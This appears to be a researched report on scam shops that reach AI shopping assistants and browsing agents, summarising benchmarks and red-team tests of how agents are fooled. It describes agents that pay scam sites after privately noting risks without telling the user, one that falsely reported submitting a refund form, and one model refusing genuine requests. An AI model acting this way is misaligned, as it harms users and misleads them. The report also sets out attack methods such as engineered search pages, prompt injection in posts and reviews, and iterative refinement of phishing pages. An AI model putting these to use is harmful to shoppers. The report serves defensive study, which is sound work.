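*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten search assistants and divided the rest of the process into three phases. The assistant first works out what the user wants and whether it needs to search. Eight of the ten clearly rewrite the question as one or more search queries. For example, "Which Russell & Bromley bags are popular?" might become "Russell & Bromley best-selling handbags" and "Russell & Bromley official shop". An attacker who guesses the rewritten queries can put those words on a fake page.

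In the next step, retrieval, the assistant sends its queries to an outside search engine or its own index, scores the pages that come back and keeps the best. The model then reads those pages and writes an answer that links to some of them. Scammers most want the link, because it takes the user to the fake site.

*Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026), a report by the marketing agency Fractl, puts an assistant's final list of sources at five to nine for questions about what to buy. So to make the list, a fake has to outrank most of the pages that mention the brand, but it doesn't have to come first.

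### Training data or live search?

An assistant can also name a shop that the model learned about in training. Planting false text in the training data is called data poisoning. It is slow and uncertain, because the text has to survive the developer's data cleaning and then change what the model says, perhaps months later. By contrast, a page found by live search can affect answers as soon as a search engine indexes it. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) points out that an attacker using search needs only pages that rank well, not access to the model, its training data or the search index.

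Memory also seems to matter less than search once the assistant has results to read. Fractl gave nine models six search results, each about a different company, and asked for up to eight recommendations. On average, the models added between 0.02 and 0.70 companies per answer from memory. They recommended a small real company in 85% to 100% of runs when the results included a page about it. Without that page, even the model with the best memory mentioned the company in only 17 of 48 runs, and some models never did.

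*Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* reports a live test in which an invented brand got into some answers with little effort. The brand did not appear when web search was off, or for 13 general searches, such as one for aluminium-free deodorants. Claude and Gemini never mentioned it.

Netcraft has seen the source of bad links shift from the models' memory to web search. In its 2025 test, most of the wrong login addresses that models gave were unregistered or unused. By June 2026, assistants were linking to working scam sites they had found on the web, according to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). One assistant, asked for the official website of the American department store Kohl's, recommended a fake shop.

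### The Russell & Bromley and Dunelm clones

The scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT about the retailer Russell & Bromley's popular bags. ChatGPT listed styles, prices and links, and some of the links led to copies of the retailer's shop. Ask Silver also found a clone of Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer. The copies offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details, according to TechSpot. Their addresses included "therussellbromleyofficial" and "russellandbromleylondon".

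Russell & Bromley's own website was gone, so a page that claimed to be the official shop would have matched a search for the brand well. That doesn't explain why a clone of Dunelm's site also got into the results, because Dunelm is still trading and has an official site.

Anna Jones of Ask Silver told *The Guardian* that the model behind ChatGPT may have been "poisoned" with cloned pages made to manipulate its answers. OpenAI's reply suggests a simpler explanation. A spokesperson said the company had removed the fraudulent sites from ChatGPT's search index. If that stopped the recommendations, the clones had come from live search, because removing a page from an index doesn't change a model already trained on it.

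At least one shopper has lost money in a similar way. Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT* describes how a reporter followed ChatGPT's recommendation to what looked like a swimwear company's official site and ordered a swimsuit and a pair of shorts at half price. The order never came, and the real company had no record of it. She noticed only afterwards that the site gave no contact details. OpenAI responded that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results and had acted against those it had identified.

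### How often does this happen?

The largest published test comes from Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, in two rounds, and collected 6,795 answers. The questions included where to buy a brand, whether it ships abroad and what its regional websites are (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

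About 9% of the answers contained a risky site, meaning a shop posing as the brand, a seller of suspected counterfeits or an abandoned web address that a scammer could take over (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

In 57% of the answers that included a risky site, the assistant recommended it as a place to shop. In another 34% it gave the link without comment, and in 9% it advised against the site. Since 9% of all answers included a risky site, assistants recommended one in about 5% of all answers.

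Answers most often included risky sites when the question was about regional shops or international delivery, at 16%. Some of the brands had no regional shop, so the user was asking for a site that did not exist, as with Russell & Bromley, and the assistants sometimes made one up. When asked where to buy Stüssy clothing, Perplexity named the unrelated "us-stussy" as the official site and vouched for its goods. Answers about well-known brands contained risky links about half as often as answers about small ones, perhaps because more genuine pages compete with the fakes.

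The rate Podqi measured fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within the same month, so any single figure for these services goes out of date quickly. Podqi chose questions a shopper might ask but did not observe real shoppers. It also sells protection against the problem it measured.

A higher figure from Podqi appeared in the press in late November. According to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), more than 18% of answers "drew on" a fake, infringing or invalid website. This figure may include every source behind an answer, not just the links in it, or it may use a broader definition of a bad site. The 9% figure is easier to interpret because its definition and sample are known.

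The same news coverage often cites Spokeo, a data company that by November 15 had found 65 online shops imitating 60 brands, including UGG, Converse and L.L. Bean. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) quotes Spokeo co-founder Harrison Tang saying that AI makes such sites much easier to build. Spokeo's count shows that fake shops exist, but it doesn't measure how often assistants recommend them.

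Netcraft's June test found a much lower rate than Podqi's. Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about large banks and retailers, and 1.7% of the 2,905 answers contained malicious links. About 58 of the 20,706 links in those answers (0.28%) were malicious. Most of the questions were about how to reach an account or login page, for which a big brand's own site is an obvious answer, and Netcraft counted only sites that attackers controlled. Podqi included small brands, counterfeit sellers and dead addresses, so both rates can be right. Podqi's test is closer to the situation of a shopper looking for a small brand's overseas shop.

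### Do assistants filter out search spam?

Scammers have manipulated search engines for decades, and Chen and colleagues tested whether the same techniques work on assistants. They collected 1,000 websites that had used such techniques to get into Google's top 50 results, with 200 sites for each of five techniques. These included cloaking and link farms, which are networks of sites that link to one another to look important. They then gave the matching queries to nine assistants, three times each, for a total of 27,000 requests.

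The assistants dropped 15.7% of the attacks by deciding not to search. Retrieval left out 98.2% of the rest, and the model omitted 85.2% of the sites that were still there when it wrote its answer. The share that got through all three phases is the product of what each let pass:

(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.0022

That is 0.22%, or about 60 of the 27,000 requests. Perplexity and a smaller service, Komo, let through the most.

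This is good news about spam but weaker evidence about cloned shops. Many of the queries were terms linked to illegal content, and others were trending words that had nothing to do with the page. The version of ChatGPT tested didn't search at all for about three quarters of the queries. A cloned handbag shop is relevant to a question about handbags, so it is harder to discard than a page stuffed with unrelated trending words. The researchers also used older models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

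In another experiment, Chen and colleagues built 450 websites to test seven techniques aimed at assistants. Two techniques doubled the rate of successful manipulation over a baseline. One filled the page with queries an assistant was likely to generate from the user's question, and the other split the text into segments. Netcraft concludes that assistants catch generic spam but not content engineered for them. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that engineered pages do better than ordinary ones, since double a low rate may still be low.

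An attacker can sometimes get into an assistant's answers just by choosing a question that no other page addresses. In February 2026 a journalist published a page on his own website declaring himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, and several major assistants repeated the claim, presumably because nobody else had written on the subject.

### Companies that do not exist

An attacker can also invent a company instead of copying one. Fractl made up names such as "Vantreno" and "Korvath", wrote a search result for each and placed it among results for five real competitors. The made-up result was a bland directory entry in some runs and a glowing review in others. Fractl ran each of the nine models 672 times, and those runs also covered real companies and different instructions.

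The table shows how often each model recommended the invented company when told only that it could use the search results. The last column comes from a related test with real companies, in which a strong review replaced the bland entry for the company listed last in the search results. It shows how many places that company rose in the answer.

| Model | Invented company recommended (%) | Places gained with a strong review |
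|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94–100 | 4.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94–100 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek | 94–100 | 2.0 |
| GLM | 94–100 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94–100 | 0.7 |
| Kimi | 94–100 | not scored |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56–65 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 56–65 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31 | −0.1 |

In Fractl's test, Claude Fable 5, the newest model, left the fake company out and explained why in 69% of runs, and recommended it in the other 31%. Those figures are less flattering than ConsumerAffairs' report that Fable 5 "consistently" identified the company as unverifiable. The older models had the same information and did far worse. Every model recommended small real companies at least 85% of the time, so Fable 5 wasn't just avoiding obscure names.

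The instructions made a large difference. When Fractl told the models to recommend only companies they were confident existed, eight of the nine listed the fake in at most 4% of runs, but gpt-oss-120b still listed it in 78%. The instruction also made some of the middle-ranking models reluctant to recommend small real companies.

Fractl sells tools for getting brands into AI answers, so it has a reason to stress how easily those answers can change, but it has published its data. The larger limitation is that Fractl wrote the search results itself. As in the tool experiments, P(found) was 1 and the models could not look the company up.

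For each of 225 products and services, Luo and Chen saved ten web pages from real search results and replaced the main brand in some of them with an invented one. They left the rest of the text unchanged, so any change in the recommendation came from the swap. With the top three pages altered, twelve models recommended the invented brand in 42.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the worst model. When models recommended the invented brand, they ranked it first more than half the time.

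The invented brand's success depended heavily on the model's prior knowledge of the market. Averaged over the models, the brand succeeded in 81.7% of cases for restaurants but 22.8% for phones and computers, where a few famous companies dominate. Users probably need advice most in markets where they don't know the names, and invented brands also succeed most easily there.

A single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases when it was the first search result. In any lower position, a single page succeeded only 1% to 4% of the time across the six open models tested. In 52.4% of the searches, the top result was on a forum, blog platform or similar site where anyone with an account can post, so an attacker can rely on the site's existing reputation instead of building up a new one.

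Several of the models made the fake more convincing by adding claims of popularity or community approval that appeared nowhere in the altered pages. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised the attack's success rate by 18 and 9 percentage points for two models that Luo and Chen tested with reasoning on and off.

Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the invented brand 47.6% of the time, somewhat less often than Opus 4.8 recommended Fractl's invented company. Fable 5, the most resistant model in Fractl's test, objected that the praise for one company came from "a single review-style result rather than independent sources". Luo and Chen's three altered pages would appear to meet that objection because they seem to confirm one another. Luo and Chen did not test Fable 5, so these studies don't show whether three fake pages would lead it to recommend an invented brand.

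Some firms already sell this kind of manipulation. On March 15, 2026, China Central Television exposed operators who posted fake reviews online and got an invented brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese assistants within hours. These firms call their work generative engine optimisation, a term that also covers honest efforts to make pages easier for assistants to use.

A fake can find victims even if it appears in only some answers. ConsumerAffairs reports that in another Fractl study, of 11,573 answers, about half the recommended brands changed when researchers repeated a question, and 85% of the recommendations went to brands outside their industry's top five. With so much turnover, an unfamiliar name would not stand out.

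### What moves a listing up

Once a fake is among the candidates, the same things that get honest sellers recommended can help it too. Most research on these influences involves real products or sellers who would deliver, so it shows a weakness an impostor could exploit rather than an attack by one.

Position in the search results is the most general of them. When all six of Fractl's search results were equally bland, the models mostly copied their order, and a real company's place in the answer matched its place in the results 88% to 100% of the time. Whoever controls the search ranking therefore controls what models that copy the order recommend. The benchmark that Affonso cites also showed a preference for top listings.

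Promotional wording can override a company's low position, but the effect varies by model. Fractl's strong review claimed a rating of 4.8 out of 5 from 2,300 customers and an editor's award. When a real company in last place had this review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked it first in 35 of 48 runs. gpt-oss-120b usually left it last, and Fable 5 never ranked it first.

Speed matters when sellers answer an agent's request with offers, as in the other test that Affonso cites. Scammers would have an advantage here, because they have no stock to check and can reply at once.

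Agents may also favour advertisers. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington had 23 models help users book flights when the platform stood to gain from a more expensive, sponsored option. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports that 15 of the models favoured that option in more than half of cases. The flights were genuine, and the conflict was between the user and the platform. But if a platform sells placements without checking the buyers, a cloned shop could pay to be favoured in the same way.

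Models tend to recommend well-known brands when the options otherwise look equal. In Fractl's tests, names such as Google Drive and HubSpot most often ranked at the top when the sources were equally bland. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found that three models recommended well-known skincare brands 100% of the time when every product had the same specifications, though a very small advantage for a rival ended this dominance. An invented company starts without this preference, but a cloned shop can benefit from it by using the brand's name, as long as the model doesn't check who owns the site.

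## Do shopping and browsing agents fall for fake sites?

Some agents do. *Scamlexity*, an August 2025 report by the security company Guardio, describes a test in which the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser bought an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. The researchers created the shop with a single request to Lovable, an AI website builder. They opened it in Comet, as if a misleading advertisement had led the user there, and told the agent to buy the watch. The agent added it to the cart and filled in the address and card number saved in the browser, without asking for confirmation.

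Comet's behavior varied between runs, and it sometimes refused or asked the user to complete the checkout. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it stopped only occasionally, but Guardio gave no counts. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes the outlet's own attempt to shop with Comet, which filled a cart but would not enter payment details. These trials show that an agent can pay a fake shop unprompted, but not how often one would.

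### How ScamWorld works

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 363 scam sites in November 2026. Real scam sites disappear quickly, and an agent tested on one could send real money to a criminal, so the researchers rebuilt the sites on their own computers. They started with 88,009 web addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported, recovered 9,152 complete pages and chose representative ones. The rebuilt scam sites are in 26 languages and cover 38 methods of fraud, including fake shops, investment schemes, rental listings and job offers. The researchers also rebuilt 53 legitimate sites so that an agent could not score well by refusing everything.

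Victims of a fake shop often discover the fraud only when nothing arrives, and an agent can't detect what a page doesn't show. Each scam site therefore displayed a warning sign before the final action, such as paying or entering a password. Under a rental site's terms, for example, the deposit went to a private owner and did not count towards the rent. About half of the scam pages already contained such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the others based on how that type of fraud usually works.

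The agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as buying an online course. It saw a screenshot, the web address and a list of the page's text and buttons, and it could take up to 60 actions. A scam counted as successful if the site's log recorded the agent completing the final action, whatever the agent then told the user. It counted as detected if the agent stopped and warned the user.

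Each model tried 377 tasks on the scam sites, once each. The table shows, in percent, how often the scams succeeded and how often the models completed tasks on the legitimate sites.

| Model | All scam sites | Brand or authority impersonation | Non-delivery fraud | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 10 | 16 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18 | 11 | 24 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18 | 11 | 27 | 100 |
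| Kimi K3 | 23 | 14 | 36 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 13 | 33 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35 | 23 | 49 | 100 |

### Which scams worked

Sites that posed as a known company or authority succeeded in 10% to 23% of attempts, depending on the model. Non-delivery fraud, in which a shop sells goods that it can't or won't supply, succeeded in 16% to 49%. Investment fraud succeeded even more often, in 34% of attempts on average.

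A cloned shop claims to be a company whose real site is at another address. A fake shop with an invented brand avoids this contradiction, and the researchers' statistical analysis suggests that this helps it fool agents. The odds of success were 2.4 times as high when a site used its own brand and a plausible matching address. A famous name may therefore help a fake shop get into an assistant's recommendations but make it less likely to fool an agent that visits the site.

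The type of request mattered even more. Agents went ahead in 28% of scams that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When the user's instructions contained a password or security code, no agent submitted it. In several of the published payment examples, the agent paid from a saved card or account balance. A fake shop that requires the agent to type in a card number might therefore succeed less than 28% of the time.

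The most successful fifth of the 363 scam sites produced 67% of all successes. Thirteen sites fooled all six models, and 186 fooled none. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe the most successful sites as looking like ordinary shops or services that ask for an ordinary payment. Criminals can copy whichever designs work, so the average success rate across all the sites probably understates what a selective attacker could achieve.

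### Noticing a risk and paying anyway

Scams succeeded in 492 of the 2,262 attempts, and in 220 of those 492 (45%) the agent named a specific risk before taking the final action. The agent booking the rental questioned the $150 deposit to a private owner and then sent it. Another agent accepted that it had to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus.

Agents expressed concern in 354 of the successful scams but went ahead anyway, and in 317 of these they justified doing so by pointing to the user's request. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. For example, if a user allowed £200 for a handbag costing £150, such an agent might also pay a £30 "release fee".

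Agents that stopped often drew the opposite conclusion from the same sort of request. In 1,230 of the 1,700 detections, they said that the user had not authorised the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its decision, and the researchers found no clear link between an explicit budget and going ahead after noting a concern.

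The user often had no chance to intervene. In 164 of the 220 cases where the agent had named a specific risk, it did so only in its internal reasoning and never in its messages. Agents that fell for the scam typically took two more actions to complete it after the warning sign appeared on the screen. They opened a page with the site's terms, reviews, contact details or company information in only 13 of the 492 cases.

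The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly whether a site was legitimate or a scam. They identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had fooled them. This doesn't prove that they had detected the fraud when they paid, because the question prompted them to look for it.

The 97% may also overstate the models' ability to spot scams. Some of the fake reviews and security seals in ScamWorld appeared only on scam sites, which made them a more reliable clue than they would be on the open web. The models cited such features on nearly every scam site but explained how the fraud worked on only a third to a half of the sites analyzed more closely. Four of the six models also labeled 2% to 9% of the legitimate sites as scams.

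The password manager company 1Password built a separate benchmark to test this gap between judging a page and acting on that judgment. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* explains that models that identify phishing pages almost perfectly can still fall for the scam when they have access to email, a browser and stored passwords.

### What one sentence of warning changed

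Wu, Liu and colleagues repeated the tasks with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. This time they added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. The scams' success rate fell from about 25% to under 2% overall, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. The warning worked almost as well on agents that had not named any risk the first time as on those that had.

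The three models completed every legitimate task without the warning and 154 of 159 with it. Even this small loss can add up when most shops are legitimate. If 1% of the sites where agents try to buy something are scams, then in 10,000 attempts the warning would prevent about 24 successful scams and block about 300 legitimate purchases. The warning may still be worth using, since the user usually loses only some time when a purchase is blocked. But the estimate of 300 is based on just five failed tasks, four of them by Qwen.

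1Password reports that a much longer text, a 1,200-word guide to thinking about threats, had a similar effect, cutting critical failures on its benchmark from 65 to 2. The company has a commercial interest in agents that handle passwords safely, but it has published both the guide and the benchmark.

Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no overall effect. With that warning, agents detected 77 scams that had previously succeeded but fell for 61 that they had previously detected. So many changes in both directions suggest that an agent's behavior on a given site often depends on chance, as it seemed to in Guardio's test. ScamWorld allowed only one attempt per task, so a site that failed to fool an agent once might succeed on another try.

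Hiding the web address raised the scams' success rate by only 2 percentage points, and just 3.2% of the agents' warnings relied on the address alone. The agents therefore seem to have recognised most scams, including clones, from the pages' content. Removing fake reviews, seals and staff pages raised the success rate by 5 points, which could be chance. If the effect is real, these features, which scammers add to win people's trust, made agents more suspicious.

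The researchers also allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites, including a search engine and services that check whether a site is genuine. Neither model did so in any of 100 attempts.

### How far the results apply

ScamWorld started its agents on the scam site, so it measures only the last term of the formula for an attack's success, P(acted on, if chosen). An agent that had searched for the shop might have seen the genuine one in the results and never opened the fake. But many fake shops on the web show no clue before payment, and these would probably succeed more often than the sites in the test.

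The study also had no human comparison group, so the results can't show whether agents are easier to fool than people. Some models speculated that they were in a test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 70% of its attempts. Removing every attempt that mentioned a test changed no model's rate by more than 8 points.

Most of the six models are the smaller, cheaper ones in their families. Larger models may do better, but *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that size alone does not solve the problem. It had 18 models run online shops through a simulated year and buy stock from 576 suppliers. About a quarter of the suppliers were frauds that inflated prices or sent defective or incomplete orders, and every model bought from some of them. Claude Opus 4.7 placed orders after 4.0% of its approaches to fraudulent suppliers, and GPT-5.6 Sol after 31.7%, though Sol made the most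 money overall.

Agents also went back to suppliers that had cheated them. Of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product the agent dealt with at least twice. The simulation never told the agent which supplier had sent a bad batch, so the agent had to keep careful records to learn from a loss. This weakness differs from the one in ScamWorld because many of the suppliers cheated only after the sale, when no warning sign could have helped.

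### When the address is the main clue

Fake login pages often look exactly like the real ones, so an agent has little besides the address to tell them apart. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on such pages in October 2026. The agent was given login details for 15 invented services, such as banks and email providers. In one part of the test, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. Half of the links led to the real service, and the rest each had one of eight faults, such as a misspelt name, a different domain ending, lookalike characters or an unencrypted connection.

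The agents sent private details to the wrong place in 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (a small, older Llama model) of the phishing cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 31.2% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the lowest rate in ScamWorld, did so in 49.9%. ScamWorld's 2% rate for login details and similar requests therefore doesn't mean that passwords are generally safe with an agent, since the pages behind that figure always contained a warning sign.

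Some of this leakage has little to do with impostors. Opus 4.8 entered the details in 90.6% of cases where the page had the correct address but no encryption, compared with 9.4% where the address was misspelt. An unencrypted connection exposes a password to eavesdroppers, but the site may still belong to the right company. Excluding the unencrypted cases lowers Opus's overall rate from 31% to about 23%.

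In another part of the test, the agent sorted an inbox without being asked to log in anywhere. Opus 4.8 leaked details in only 1.8% of the phishing cases, but it failed to act on 88.3% of the legitimate messages that required a login. GPT-5-mini acted on more of the legitimate messages but leaked details in 14.1% of the phishing cases.

Caution also reduced completion of legitimate tasks much more in CredLeakBench than in ScamWorld. When the user worded a login request cautiously, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell by 50.5 percentage points, and its completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 46.9 points. The difference probably comes from the pages. In ScamWorld, a warned agent could find suspicious terms on the scam sites but not on the legitimate ones. In CredLeakBench, the genuine and fake pages could look the same, so a cautious agent that didn't know the official address had little reason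 to trust either.

Giving the agent the official address and telling it to compare that with the site's address worked better. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed 23.4 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. With this instruction, agents still entered details on unencrypted pages because the site's name matched.

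An agent can avoid the fake site and still fail to complete the user's task. Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues created 672 cases in which a phishing email arrived while the user had real business with the company it impersonated. The correct site's address was in the saved account details or an earlier email. The models ignored the fake link and logged in at the correct site in at most 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked anything, but it also never reached the correct site.

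An attacker can also send an agent to another site partway through a purchase. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) changed the link that the agent needed next so that it led to a different page or domain. The change didn't show in the screenshot but appeared in the description of the page's structure that the agent also received. GPT-5.1 resisted misleading pop-ups and banners but consistently missed the changed link, even with safety rules against clicking anything that might lead off the site.

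### Agents that suspect a scam and still hand over data

Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, also found that agents can suspect a site is a scam and still give it personal data. They built 91 scam sites and gave four models a user's profile, including a social security number, a payment card and a password. The models were again mainly small, and most dated from late 2025. When given no advice on privacy, they submitted at least one of the most sensitive details in 72.7% of about 1,800 sessions, from 54.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93.1% for Gemini 3 Flash.

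The researchers then tried three kinds of advice. A one-line privacy reminder lowered the average to 62.4%, a phishing checklist lowered it to 51.9%, and an instruction to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe lowered it to 49.4%. Even with this last instruction, agents that had called a site suspicious submitted sensitive details 35.9% of the time. One of them, running on Llama 4 Scout, submitted the card number and social security number before saying that it strongly suspected a scam.

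These prompts helped far less than the one-sentence warning in ScamWorld. The difference is probably due in part to the older models, since none of the advice changed Llama 4 Scout's behavior much. Some of the 91 sites also contained planted instructions for the agent, so the results mix impostors with prompt injection. A warning that nearly eliminates one set of scams may therefore be much less effective against another set or with another model.

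Pressure to act quickly made no clear difference. Roy, Halder and colleagues compared pairs of sites that were identical except that one had features such as countdown timers. The agents leaked slightly less on the sites with these features, but the difference could be chance. The researchers suggest that a countdown doesn't make an agent feel rushed the way it does a person.

### Pages adapted to agents

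The sites in ScamWorld imitate scams that criminals built to fool people. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the kinds of deception that work best on agents. The researchers wrote 500 tasks for five open-source browsing agents, all running on GPT-4o, and placed a misleading pop-up, form field or similar request on each page. The agents did what the attacker wanted in 67.5% of cases.

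The attacks worked best when the page contradicted what the agent knew about a company or account but asked only for something the user's task required. These attacks succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 53% when the requested action also went against the user's instructions. This suggests that cloned shops will be hard to defend against, because they ask the agent only for a payment it already intends to make. Requests from a supposedly trusted source succeeded in 75.8% of cases, and removing words such as "official" and "bank" from those pages lowered that rate.

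Wu, Hong and colleagues also built a defence called Supervisor. Before a risky action, a language model checks whether the page conflicts with known facts, such as a company's real address, and whether the action goes beyond what the user asked for. Supervisor cut successful attacks by 78.1% on average, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. It worked about equally well with seven models doing the checking. But it needs those known facts, and it made mistakes when the user's request was vague. The researchers did not test attackers who tried to get around it.

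GPT-4o is an old model, and none of these benchmarks let an attacker learn from an agent's reactions. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* describes a later experiment in which an automated process used Comet's reactions to improve a fake site. It started with a deliberately crude login page for a pet shop, recorded why Comet found the page suspicious, had another AI system revise it and tried again. Comet rejected three versions. It accepted the fourth, entered the login details and told the user it had submitted a refund form, although there was no such form. The process took less than four minutes.

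This was one demonstration on one browser, by a company that sells scam protection, and it doesn't give a success rate. But it shows how quickly private testing can get a scam page past an agent, so even if agents rarely fall for existing scams, that may not last. Comet's detailed objections made the testing easier, but an attacker who sees only whether the agent pays can still learn from repeated attempts.

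## Do defences against prompt injection also stop impostors?

Defences against prompt injection only partly protect against impostors. The newest models rarely follow instructions that an attacker plants on a web page, but an impostor's page can make false claims instead, and these defences do much less against those.

### Orders and false facts

Suppose a criminal has cloned the handbag retailer's shop and wants AI agents to buy there. The criminal could hide a sentence on the page ordering agents to ignore other shops. This is indirect prompt injection, and a filter that looks for text addressed to agents has a good chance of catching it. The criminal could instead write that this is the retailer's official shop and that thousands of customers recommend it. Genuine shops make the same claims, and the text contains no instruction for the filter to detect.

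In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on 13 models. They asked 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some of the real search results with pages promoting a product or service of the attacker's choice. The table shows how often the models recommended it, in percent.

| What the attacker planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
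|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden orders on one page | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden false evidence on one page | 2.4 | 18.2 | 0 | 0 |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2 | 27.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8 | 72.7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| An authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2 | 65.9 | 2.3 | 0 |

The top two rows give the fairest comparison, because the text was in the same invisible parts of the page and differed only in whether it gave orders or stated false facts. On Gemini 3 Flash, the orders worked for one question and the false facts for eight. Eight of the 13 models resisted both. The differences in the lower rows are larger partly because of the number of pages and because the claims were visible. On Gemini 3 Flash, going from one supporting page to three different ones raised the success rate from 39% to 77%, while repeating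 the same page made little difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 can resist false facts, but it may also reject genuine products. When the researchers asked it to recommend skills for the assistant OpenClaw, with no attack under way, it gave no useful answer in any of ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but when three fake pages praised an invented skill, it recommended that skill every time and supplied the command to install it.

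### Posts and reviews that redirect agents

Attackers can mix instructions with false facts. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Columbia University and the University of Maryland built an online shop for a refrigerator that doesn't exist. They advertised it in Reddit posts containing instructions for agents to continue on the shop's website, which had a form for the user's card details.

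Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer, gave away the card number and address in 10 out of 10 trials that began at such a post. With similar posts, it downloaded and ran a program from a deliberately suspicious website in 10 out of 10 trials, and sent a scam email from the user's account in another 10 out of 10. The researchers had also successfully attacked a second agent, MultiOn, but it went offline before they could measure a success rate.

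When Li, Zhou and colleagues gave Computer Use the link to the refrigerator shop directly, the attack failed all ten times. They conclude that the agent trusted the shop because a well-known platform had led it there. The agent is old and the instructions were blunt, so the 100% rates are weak evidence about current models.

In another experiment, they manipulated an agent without giving it orders. They added one fabricated document, presented as the most efficient method, to a collection of more than 10,000 chemical recipes. PaperQA, an agent that searches scientific literature, retrieved that document in all 100 trials when asked for the best recipe.

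The security company F-Secure tested a message that sounds like a helpful tip. In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala describes building a marketplace and an agent that ran on Claude Haiku, a small, cheap model. She told the agent to buy a spring coat. One product review mentioned a 30% discount code available on another website, which was a phishing site. In 12 of 100 runs, the agent went there and submitted the user's name, date of birth and social security number, and it almost never told the user.

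Textbook injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, didn't seem to work on the same agent. A saving on the coat was relevant to the user's request, which probably made the tip more convincing than a bare order. Kankaala had deliberately given the agent vague instructions, so the 12% rate isn't an estimate for commercial agents.

Guardio's PromptFix attack also presents the attacker's request as help with the task. Hidden text on a fake captcha page told the Comet browser that it could solve the captcha for its user. Comet then clicked a button that downloaded a file.

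Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, measured how much this relevance matters. They planted instructions in the reviews and product details of a working test shop and tested two browsing agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks succeeded 42% to 69% of the time, depending on the combination of agent and model. In a separate test of diverted purchases, the two agents bought the attacker's product in 71% and 79% of cases when it belonged to the category the user wanted, and in 31% and 28% when it didn't.

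### How the defences work

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the content it reads. They show it many pages and emails containing planted instructions and reward it for completing the user's task anyway. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to generate attacks for this training, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A filter is a separate program that checks a page for planted instructions and blocks the page if it finds any. Ordinary pages contain many instructions too, such as button labels and help text. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that a filter also has to tell planted instructions apart from legitimate content when both concern the user's task. For instance, an invoice with instructions to pay it may be fraudulent or legitimate.

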